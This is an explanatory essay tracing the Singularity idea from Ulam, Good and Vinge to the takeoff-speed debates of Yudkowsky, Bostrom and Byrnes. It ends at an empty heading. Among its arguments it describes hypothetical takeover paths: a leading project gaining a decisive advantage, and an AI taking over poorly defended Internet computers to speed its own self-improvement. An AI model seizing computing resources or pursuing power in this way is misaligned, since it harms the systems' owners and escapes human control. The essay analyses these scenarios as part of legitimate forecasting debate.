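# The Singularity as a sudden break, and the challenge from gradual AI development

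## What the early Singularity idea claimed

The Singularity is a predicted point in history at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes earlier ways of understanding the future useless. Mathematicians and science fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Discussion of it now mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

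In the familiar version of the Singularity, a small or secret project builds a strong AI that appears suddenly and complete. So far, companies have instead released a long series of improving systems in public, which many people take as evidence against the Singularity. Others reply that smooth progress can still end in a very fast acceleration. How much this history counts against the early writers depends on what they predicted, and the familiar version includes at least one claim they did not argue for.

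### An obituary and an ultraintelligent machine

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off toward infinity and stops giving meaningful results (SF Encyclopedia, *Singularity*).

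Ulam's sentence doesn't support strong conclusions. It is a paraphrase, so nobody can tell whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity", and Ulam admitted in a 1957 letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer that he wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The conversation was also about technology in general, not intelligent machines.

The British statistician Irving John Good brought them in. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed text of a lecture at IBM, discussed how one might design a machine that learns somewhat as a brain does. Once a machine is good enough, Good reasoned there, people can put it to work designing a better one, and at that point an "explosion" will occur. The best-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into a few sentences,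 which unpack like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, including one better than itself.
4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn, and will.
5. Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine.

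*Conclusion:* there will be an "intelligence explosion", and it will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the definition and the point about design explicitly, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He covered the middle steps more briefly, and the philosopher David Chalmers filled them in. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that a machine designed by humans that is better at design than they are can design something better than itself. The series then continues as long as every machine does what it can.

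Good's premises don't guarantee the explosion that he wrote would "unquestionably" follow, because they leave open how large each improvement is. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer and the series never ends, but no machine is ever 22 percent better than the first. An explosion happens only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. That depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, which is an empirical question.

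The premises also leave the timing open. Chalmers restated the argument in three steps: human-level AI, then AI beyond the most intelligent human, then AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He said the second and third steps would each come "soon after" the one before, which he defined as within decades. He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, and noted that some people would say days. He also added the condition "absent defeaters" to allow for a disaster, a deliberate ban or a lack of interest. Good's reasoning is compatible with these exceptions and with any timescale from days to decades.

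Good expected rapid progress because of a guess about cost. The engineer B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. If he was right, the range of human intelligence is narrow, and AI would surpass it almost as soon as it reached it.

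### Vinge and the old models

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its name. By his own account, he first used the term on a scientific panel in 1982. He then used it in print in a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point that nobody could see into, like the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking to explain the metaphor. At a black hole's singularity, the laws of science and the ability to predict break down.

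As a fiction writer, Vinge found that he could no longer extrapolate honestly to a story set more than a century ahead. To keep such a world intelligible, a writer had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. Vinge (1993) generalised from this problem in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and described the Singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Those models are the ordinary ways people project the future from the past, and they all rest on the assumption that human minds do the inventing. Vinge drew a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die by it, while humans can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster again would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals, and human experience would be a poor guide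 to what it did next.

Vinge's idea is narrower than the remark in the obituary. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". Von Neumann's idea was that technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. For Vinge, the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans. He had written in 1993 that without this there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

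People usually picture the Singularity as an AI project that succeeds. Vinge gave four routes to it, and that is one of them:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology finds ways to improve the human intellect.

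Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, and that the Internet was progressing fastest of the amplification projects he listed. The first three of his routes to it depend on better hardware, so he based his dates on how steadily hardware was improving. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, the end of that range is four years away.

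Vinge's description of the lead-up to the Singularity matters most for the argument from gradual progress. He wrote that the Singularity would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs until the notion becomes a commonplace", and that it might still be a great surprise when it happened. He listed symptoms to watch for beforehand. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would spread faster and quickly come to seem ordinary. Critics of machine intelligence would get favorable press coverage for a while yet.

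Vinge predicted decades of visible, improving, much-discussed AI, so such progress is consistent with his account. It is only weak evidence for it, though, because AI that improved for decades and then stalled would look the same for most of that time. Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity never came. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the design work needed for further improvements, and the result would be a golden age and also an end of progress.

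### Four claims in one picture

The familiar story of the Singularity makes four claims: that the change is sudden, that the AI's makers develop it in secret, that the AI arrives as a complete system, and that nobody can predict what follows. These claims are independent. For example, development could be gradual or sudden whether or not it was secret. The early authors did not hold all four.

| | Sudden | Secret | Complete on arrival | Nobody can predict what follows |
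|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, on von Neumann | Accelerating, with no trigger named | No | No | Human affairs cease in their known form |
| Good | Yes, once the machine exists | No | No, people have to teach it | In part |
| Vinge | Yes, perhaps within days or months | No | In one aside | Yes |

Good and Vinge agree most fully on **suddenness**, which both expected after a threshold was crossed. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good defined "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred in any science, and imagined medicine making giant strides every month. Vinge expected the event itself to be faster than any technical revolution so far, and asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He later became less sure of the pace, or at least treated it as a topic for debate. The outline of his *Talk for Accelerating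 Change 2005* (2005) has a heading for soft takeoffs versus hard ones. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, slowly in a soft takeoff and quickly in a hard one.

Neither man's argument involves secrecy, and Good imagined something closer to a public effort. In 1962 he supposed that America and Russia might build the first two machines, which would then meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to join into one. He thought it desirable to have a single machine, sooner or later, under United Nations control. In 1965 he doubted that anyone would put up more than about 100 million pounds for the machine, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building it first. He hoped that impressive feats by humans and computers working closely together, by 1980 or so, would encourage large grants. He added that the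 machine would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

Vinge came a little closer than Good to the idea of a secret project. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures someone else gets it first. He used this to argue that governments could not stop the Singularity, though it could also support a story about hidden military laboratories. His remark that the event might surprise even the researchers involved is about what they could foresee, not about secrecy. The idea of a single project outrunning the rest of the world came from later writers, chiefly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. The fact that AI is developed in public is therefore evidence against their addition, but not against what Good and Vinge claimed.

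Good expected the machine to start out ignorant and need teaching, rather than arrive as a complete system. In his 1962 sketch, the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times more, and a small percentage on top of that would produce a baby Newton. Its makers would then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In the 1965 version, an instructor likewise teaches the machine, using ordinary language and rewards and punishments like a child's. Good therefore described development in a few stages, which would follow quickly after the lizard-level machine.

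Vinge also expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation". He describes a sudden awakening only in a bracketed joke, in which astonished researchers protest that all their previous models were catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. The record of AI contradicts this line more clearly than any other in the essay, because the models that came before today's best ones were already doing useful work for millions of people. His second and third routes, a network with its users and an interface between people and machines, don't involve a sudden awakening at all, because both would develop in the open as people used them.

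**Unpredictability** is mainly Vinge's claim. He told *Wired* in 1995 that things past the singularity are "completely unknowable" (the passage is archived by Elon University). Good was less absolute. He wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" and asked who he was to guess what design principles later machines would devise. But he still imagined many of the effects, including overpopulation after the defeat of disease and unemployment from efficient robots.

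The strong form of the claim, that the world after the Singularity is completely unknowable, is hard to sustain. When members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum of technological optimists, debated Vinge's idea in 1998, the computer scientist Hal Finney answered that people might be like ants beside such an intelligence and still get some things right about it, as ants do about humans. In 1993 Vinge himself distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never produce any human insight. He then argued that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, which implies that this world is not completely unknowable. The defensible version of the claim is that forecasts get much worse, starting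 with those that rest on human motives and human working speed.

### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the same word to a much larger audience with the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but meant something else by it. Kurzweil made predictions by extending exponential trends, which the discussion forum LessWrong's entry on the term says include computer chips, Internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil predicted the Singularity for 2045 and, according to Chalmers, human-level AI by 2030.

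Like Kurzweil, Vinge extrapolated hardware trends to estimate when the Singularity would come. But he expected the extrapolation to fail at that point, whereas Kurzweil thinks the smoothness of the curve makes the future predictable. Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that the strong forms of these two positions conflict, because anyone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that such minds are predictable and won't speed up the trend.

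An exponential curve has no singularity. If computers double in speed every two years, they are about a thousand times faster after twenty years and about a million times faster after forty, but there is no year in which the curve breaks or becomes infinite. If 2045 is special, it must be because the curve crosses some threshold that year.

For a true singularity the doublings themselves have to speed up. Chalmers described such a case, the "speed explosion", which he traced to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Let human-level AIs design computer processors, and let speed double with every two years of work as the AIs themselves experience it. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years. If *t* is the number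 of years since the start, the speed at each doubling is

speed = 4 / (4 − *t*)

times the original: 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and infinite at four. Chalmers added at once that physics would stop the process somewhere short of infinity, and he preferred to use "singularity" for Good's chain of machines designing better machines, whether or not anything diverges.

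### Continuous and still steep

That curve has no jump before the fourth year. This is easy to miss because "gradual" in everyday speech means both "without jumps" and "slow", two meanings that must be distinguished in the dispute over the Singularity.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. For example, ratings of chess programs had followed a fairly steady upward trend until 2007, when they jumped by an amount that would have taken a little over five years at previous rates. AI Impacts excludes the first appearance of a thing, because the count of any new invention goes from zero to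 one, which this measure would treat as infinitely many years of progress, an uninformative result. The group also uses judgment in deciding how to extend the old trend, so the size of a jump is partly a matter of opinion.

Continuous progress has no large jumps above trend, but it can reach any speed. For example, a field might make one year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, in the first twelve months, and each further year's worth in 20 percent less time than the one before. The second step would take 9.6 months, the third 7.7 months, the tenth about seven weeks and the twentieth about five days. Each step would be the same size as the last and only somewhat quicker, yet the first ten would take nearly four and a half years and the next ten less than six months.

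An intelligence explosion might look like that. AI Impacts says it would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that it would be much like one to the people living through it if growth became fast enough quickly enough. How sudden it looks also depends on how often people measure it. Someone with weekly readings from this imaginary field would see a smooth curve bending upward, while someone with readings only from the start and end of those last six months would record a jump of ten years.

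## The case for a sudden break

Good and Vinge expected a fast change but did not tie it to a single project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the single-project version. They argued that an AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time, and that the team controlling it could then stay ahead of all its rivals. The second claim depends heavily on the first, because slow improvement gives rivals time to copy the leader.

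### Seed AI

Around 2000, Yudkowsky began writing about a "seed AI", an AI that its programmers design to understand and rewrite its own code. It wouldn't have to start out very intelligent, only good enough at improving itself to eventually carry on without its programmers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom contrasted it with the child-like machine that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had proposed. Turing's machine would learn a great deal but keep roughly the same architecture, while a seed AI would change its architecture too.

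Yudkowsky defended the idea of a sudden break in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had improved brains, and brains had improved human knowledge, but nobody had used that knowledge to redesign the brain. An AI that rewrites its own code would be using its knowledge to improve its own intelligence.

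In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 5 percent a year, $100 earns $500 in interest over a century if the owner spends each payment, and about $13,000 if the owner reinvests it. Growth in the first case is linear, *y = mt*. In the second, growth is proportional to the amount already there, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so it is exponential.

He thought a loop like this would almost always either die out, because improvements failed to produce further ones, or run away. A summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the day before, gives the two outcomes as "flatline, or FOOM". For an AI to improve at a pace humans could follow, further improvements would have to get harder at just the right rate, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". Computing power had grown at a steady exponential rate while humans did the research, and he thought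 it would be odd for the same curve to continue once the improving computers did the research themselves.

Yudkowsky put the time from the critical point to superintelligence at "weeks or less" in a 2008 chapter, which a critic, Luuk (2026), quotes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In *Hard Takeoff*, though, Yudkowsky said that no mathematics could predict the path. When a reader called Phil asked how he could then rule out a slower path, he replied that astronomers can estimate how small a region of space the asteroid Apophis must pass through to hit Earth without knowing exactly where it will go.

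That reply works if the AI's speed could fall almost anywhere in a very wide range. Phil pointed out that the AI's speed starts out tied to human speed, because people do all the early work on it, possibly for many years, and it still depends on them for parts afterwards. Another reader noted that *m* in the equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Both objections seem right on a careful reading of the equation, because a closed loop fixes the shape of the growth but something else has to make it fast.

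### Where the speed could come from

One possible cause of a sudden break is a missing insight. Suppose a mind needs ten working parts and performs only as well as the worst of them. If researchers bring nine parts up to a score of 100 while the tenth stays at 3, the whole system scores 3 and looks like a failure. When somebody fixes the tenth part, the score jumps straight to 100. Bostrom described how an AI could similarly leap from below human level to far above it if programmers lack one key insight for a long time while everything else improves. A small team could then build such a system first, because the other nine parts are already in the literature and the team needs only the tenth.

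Engineers usually find out whether a part is good by running the whole machine, so the argument's weak point is its assumption that researchers can perfect nine parts before the machine works.

Yudkowsky's own best guess was that the decisive ability would be AI theory. The AI would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just edit its own code line by line, and he expected it to gain that skill only when it was near human depth in general. It could then redesign itself the way its makers had designed it, and he expected the real runaway self-improvement to begin at that point.

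**A threshold of generality** is the candidate with the best-known evidence, which comes from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It goes like this:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main structures, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have no extra module for engineering.
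2. The main visible difference is size. Human brains are three or four times larger.
3. The change happened by small steps over millions of years.
4. Humans have nevertheless gone to the moon, and chimpanzees have not come close.

At some point in a gradual process, a little more of the same thing produced a very different result, and this could also happen with AI.

Nuclear fission shows how a small, smooth change can produce a sudden break. In a pile of uranium, the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If the pile starts with 100,000 neutrons and the factor is 0.99, about four are left after a thousand generations. If the factor is 1.01, there are about two billion. The individual collisions are much the same in both cases, and an instrument that measured only the multiplication factor would show a tiny, smooth increase.

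In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold, which is a weaker claim than people sometimes remember. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex adaptations to build up, so the human advantage might come from a cascade of changes rather than one final addition. Evolution also can't leave an animal unable to function until one last part is added, since every intermediate animal has to survive.

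Culture is a bigger problem for the argument. People with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and a human who grew up alone would not build a rocket. So much of the gap in step 4 comes from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on. AI systems trained on human writing get that knowledge at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not work as thresholds for AI, and suggest that long-term memory or continuous learning might be the "missing piece" instead.

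Greater size alone now looks unlikely to cause a sudden break. According to the supplement, OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 within four years. That growth is equivalent to repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human about five times. The models became far more useful, but no single increase gave OpenAI a permanent lead over the rest of the industry.

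The last candidate is **unused computing power**, or a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky noted that ordinary chips in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, a ratio of 20 million to one. Nobody should expect thought to speed up by that factor, because a chip cycle and a neuron firing don't do equal work, but he suspected that a mid-sized cluster of computers with the right software could think much faster than a person. If software is limiting AI, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, and the first program that uses it properly gains all the accumulated speed at once.

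An AI could also suddenly gain hardware through its own actions. Yudkowsky imagined one running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its current list of changes would take fifty years to complete. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or legally rents a great many. If 10,000 times the hardware makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, those changes take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement to its code also runs on all the new hardware, so self-improvement that had been dying out may start to sustain itself.

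In his view, more hardware can't make the wrong method work. He would not have feared Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense facts that Hanson had praised in the same debate, even if it ran on a computer the size of the moon. The overhang he had in mind has also shrunk in one respect, because AI companies now buy enormous numbers of chips and keep them busy. A new overhang would have to come from software that gets far more out of each chip.

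### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put all of these mechanisms into one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power (*O*) is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance (*R*) is how hard the AI is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces little improvement. The AI's intelligence (*I*) grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

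At first people supply the effort. If both their effort and the recalcitrance stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. As the AI improves, it does more of the work, and Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which it does most of it. From then on *O* grows with *I*. The simplest assumption is that *O* = *I*, and how intelligence grows then depends on *R*.

The first case is constant recalcitrance, *R* = *k*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and the solution is *I* = *I*₀e^(*t*/*k*), where *I*₀ is the initial intelligence. Intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69*k*. This growth may be quick or slow depending on *k*, but no date marks a sudden break.

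Now let recalcitrance fall in proportion as intelligence rises, so that an AI twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve: *R* = *k*/*I*. The AI gains twice over, because it puts in more effort and each unit of effort buys more. The equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k*, with the solution

*I* = *I*₀ / (1 − *I*₀*t*/*k*)

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = *k*/*I*₀, when intelligence becomes infinite. This is the same curve as Solomonoff's speed explosion, and the same physical limits apply.

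Bostrom was mainly interested in constant and falling recalcitrance, but the formula also covers an AI that gets harder to improve. Every case in the table starts at an intelligence of 1, with *k* equal to one year.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Intelligence after *t* years | Time to 2 | Time to 4 | Time to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | 1/(1 − *t*) | 6 months | 9 months | 9 hours short of a year |
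| Stays constant | e^*t* | 8 months | 17 months | 6.9 years |
| Rises with the square root | (1 + *t*/2)² | 10 months | 2 years | 61 years |
| Rises in proportion | 1 + *t* | 1 year | 3 years | 999 years |

The cases are hard to tell apart at the first doubling but differ enormously by the time of a thousandfold increase. The square-root case also doesn't fit "flatline or FOOM" well, because the AI improves itself forever and gains more each year than the year before, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. Any exponent between zero and one gives this general kind of growth, so it doesn't require exact tuning.

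Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance near human level, including the missing insight and the hardware overhang. Another was a content overhang: an AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people have written. Developers of language models have since used much of that text, publicly and over several years, by training each model on a large part of the Internet. The same text can't now produce a sudden jump unless a new method lets models learn much more from it.

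The formula alone can't settle the dispute. Nobody has a unit of intelligence that gives "twice as intelligent" a clear meaning, and researchers can measure recalcitrance only by watching how much progress a given effort produces. But the formula does imply that anyone arguing for a sudden break has to show that recalcitrance stays low, or falls, while AI takes over the work.

### From a fast takeoff to a single winner

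Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts "minutes, hours, or days" (quoted in Luuk). A moderate takeoff takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely of the three.

He then asked whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate all others. In past technology races, the runner-up usually trailed by months or a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. If a takeoff lasts a few days, the leader will almost certainly finish before the next project begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

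The formula likewise implies that a modest lead becomes decisive only if growth accelerates sharply within the time the follower would need to catch up. If two projects follow the constant-recalcitrance curve six months apart, the leader is always about 1.65 times as capable as the follower. With falling recalcitrance and the same lag, the leader's capability reaches 1,000 when the follower's has only just reached 2.

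Secrecy makes such a lead easier to keep, but Bostrom did not treat it as essential. A theory-driven AI project might need little more than talented people and ordinary computers, which are much harder for a government to spot than a uranium plant. He left open how large the successful project would be. One of his scenarios was a lone laboratory, but he also took seriously the possibility that a state would notice a promising project and take it over, and that a large national programme would win.

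Luuk disputes the argument's step from intelligence to dominance. Inventing a new weapon or manufacturing process takes experiments, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Luuk simulated agents that differ in how often they choose the best available hypothesis to test. Even an agent that always chose the best one needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were about 100 times faster. This limit follows largely from the model's design, because intelligence in the model can't shorten a test or replace it with a calculation. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work avoids most of the delay, and Yudkowsky's AI begins with such work when it takes over other people's computers. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that an AI could develop new physical technology within days than against the claim that it could rapidly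 seize computing power.

### Byrnes and the next method

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, still expects something close to the original story. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) rejects the view that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, lie on a smooth path to superintelligence. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance hold that view. He thinks someone will find a different method, probably in 5 to 25 years, and that it will then go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most. He doesn't rule out a single training run making that jump within a week.

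Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. The brain's design has to fit into a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with that one design, without anyone modifying it for each task. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", mainly in the cortex's learning algorithm. He thinks LLMs lack this core and that AI companies compensate with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

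Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do research to adapt AI to each new job, whereas most people who expect AGI imagine that AIs will do that research. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, and he expects one AGI design to do the same.

He therefore expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research once the new method does anything impressive. He estimates millions of person-years for the same step in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress based on LLMs. LLMs become useful early because they imitate human text, and he thinks it is unclear how to take them far beyond what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from scratch, so it would look useless for most of its development. He argues that anything that could block it from superintelligence would also have blocked it from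 using language or doing serious intellectual work.

In terms of Bostrom's formula, *AI 2027* predicts that recalcitrance will be high and rising, but that optimisation power will rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to collapse when the method changes. His takeoff doesn't need self-improvement, because he thinks the decisive change will already have happened by the time an AI is excellent at AI research.

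He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing power that went into training LLMs in 2022. If so, tens of thousands of groups could do it, which brings back the old picture of a small team. The project would be more obscure than secret, since the researchers he worries about publish their toy models openly. He expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have finished testing, let alone released a product.

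He also thinks intermediate systems wouldn't protect anyone. If moderately capable AGIs spread around the world for five years first, they would take the opportunities for profit and power they could see, but a far more capable successor would still find many they had missed. Adding a few more stages wouldn't help, he argues, because at least one step would still be large enough to overwhelm everything before it.

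Byrnes illustrates the speed with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond that took little extra work. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to MIRI's position, also uses the example of Go, in which AI went within about a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

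A reader's reply to Byrnes's post disputes the analogy. The reader argues that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the full range of human skill, and that professionals are only at the top of that range. The reader estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go took 30 to 300 times more computing power. LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they still took years of research. Before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a data centre should be able to automate much of AI research with a clumsier version of the same method, probably combined with LLMs.

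New technologies usually start out as incomplete early versions, so the burden of proof is on Byrnes here. He argues that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new method do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. The reader suggests efficiency, since early versions might need 1,000 times the computing power of a brain, and closing that gap would take a while.

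Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has already found such a powerful method. He concedes that such delays are rare for very profitable technologies, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases. He also draws a comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to find. He expects LLMs to help find the new method only as ordinary software tools do. If they helped much more than that, the companies with the best LLMs would have an advantage over the small outside group.

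Others share Byrnes's doubts about LLMs but not his view of what would come next. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has said that scaling LLMs alone won't produce human-level AI, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes heavily funded attempts to develop alternatives. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a 25 percent chance of an advance as big as the LLM within three years. It predicts that the large companies would immediately apply their existing computing power to the new approach, so progress would resume roughly where LLMs left off.

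### What the success of language models counts against

Years of public, steadily improving LLMs count most clearly against the expectation that a small team would build superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and long-standing critic of Yudkowsky on this subject, has faulted him for once expecting it to come from a small group rather than a large industry. So far, companies with enormous budgets have built the leading systems.

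The evidence on speed is weaker. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument is about what happens after AI takes over AI research, and people did most of that research while LLMs were improving. But his remark about computers doing their own research implies a test. If AIs come to do nearly all the work and progress stays on its old curve, then gradual progress is possible under a wider range of conditions than he thought.

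Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the length of tasks AIs can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, has grown roughly exponentially. But they argue that a quantity that grows smoothly can still cross a threshold, and that nobody knows where the thresholds are. In another part of the supplement, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, they say the answer is unclear and note that researchers keep overcoming limits that people once thought permanent.

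They consider a very fast takeoff "decently likely", but the book's main conclusion doesn't depend on it, since they expect superintelligence to be fatal whether it arrives quickly or slowly. A slow takeoff would therefore refute only their view on timing. They name no capability or date at which a threshold must appear, so each further year of smooth progress is only weak evidence against one.

Their review of the following year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), describes one event that partly fits. According to the review, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state in its Mythos model by March 2026. The company announced a programme to limit the damage in April. This dangerous ability appeared without much warning, but in a large, well-known company that made it public within weeks.

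Bostrom's book came out before LLMs existed, and its claims about a single winner depend on a fast takeoff. If several projects stayed close together all the way to superintelligence, that would mean the takeoff was too slow, or the lead too short, for a decisive advantage. Close competition before the takeoff doesn't show this, because Bostrom expected the leader to pull away during the takeoff.

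Byrnes gives the simplest answer, that LLMs are a different technology. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he argues that their abilities still come mostly from imitating text, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, adds a comparatively small adjustment. A small adjustment can have large effects. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each one right 10 percent of the time will practically never solve it. If its accuracy on each step rises to 95 percent, it will solve the problem about a third of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

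In the discussion below that post, he applied this to the mathematical results that LLMs had produced by the summer of 2026. He wrote that mathematicians could absorb these results quickly with concepts they already had, whereas AlphaZero had rebuilt and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go by itself.

He would be proved wrong if LLMs reached superintelligence, and in 2025 he expected to find out "quite soon". An earlier test would be whether an LLM can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, which he thinks will never happen. He admits that he finds it hard to say which lesser tasks future LLMs will be unable to do. His theory also predicts that the new method will look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence arrives, so its absence today is little evidence for or against him.

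## The case for continuous progress

Byrnes's brain-like AI and the AI with one missing part both require a period when the best systems are close to being enormously powerful but nobody gets much use out of them. People who expect continuous progress doubt that such a period would last. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be worth a lot of money, so somebody would build it first, and somebody else would have built a slightly worse one before that.

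### Many small innovations

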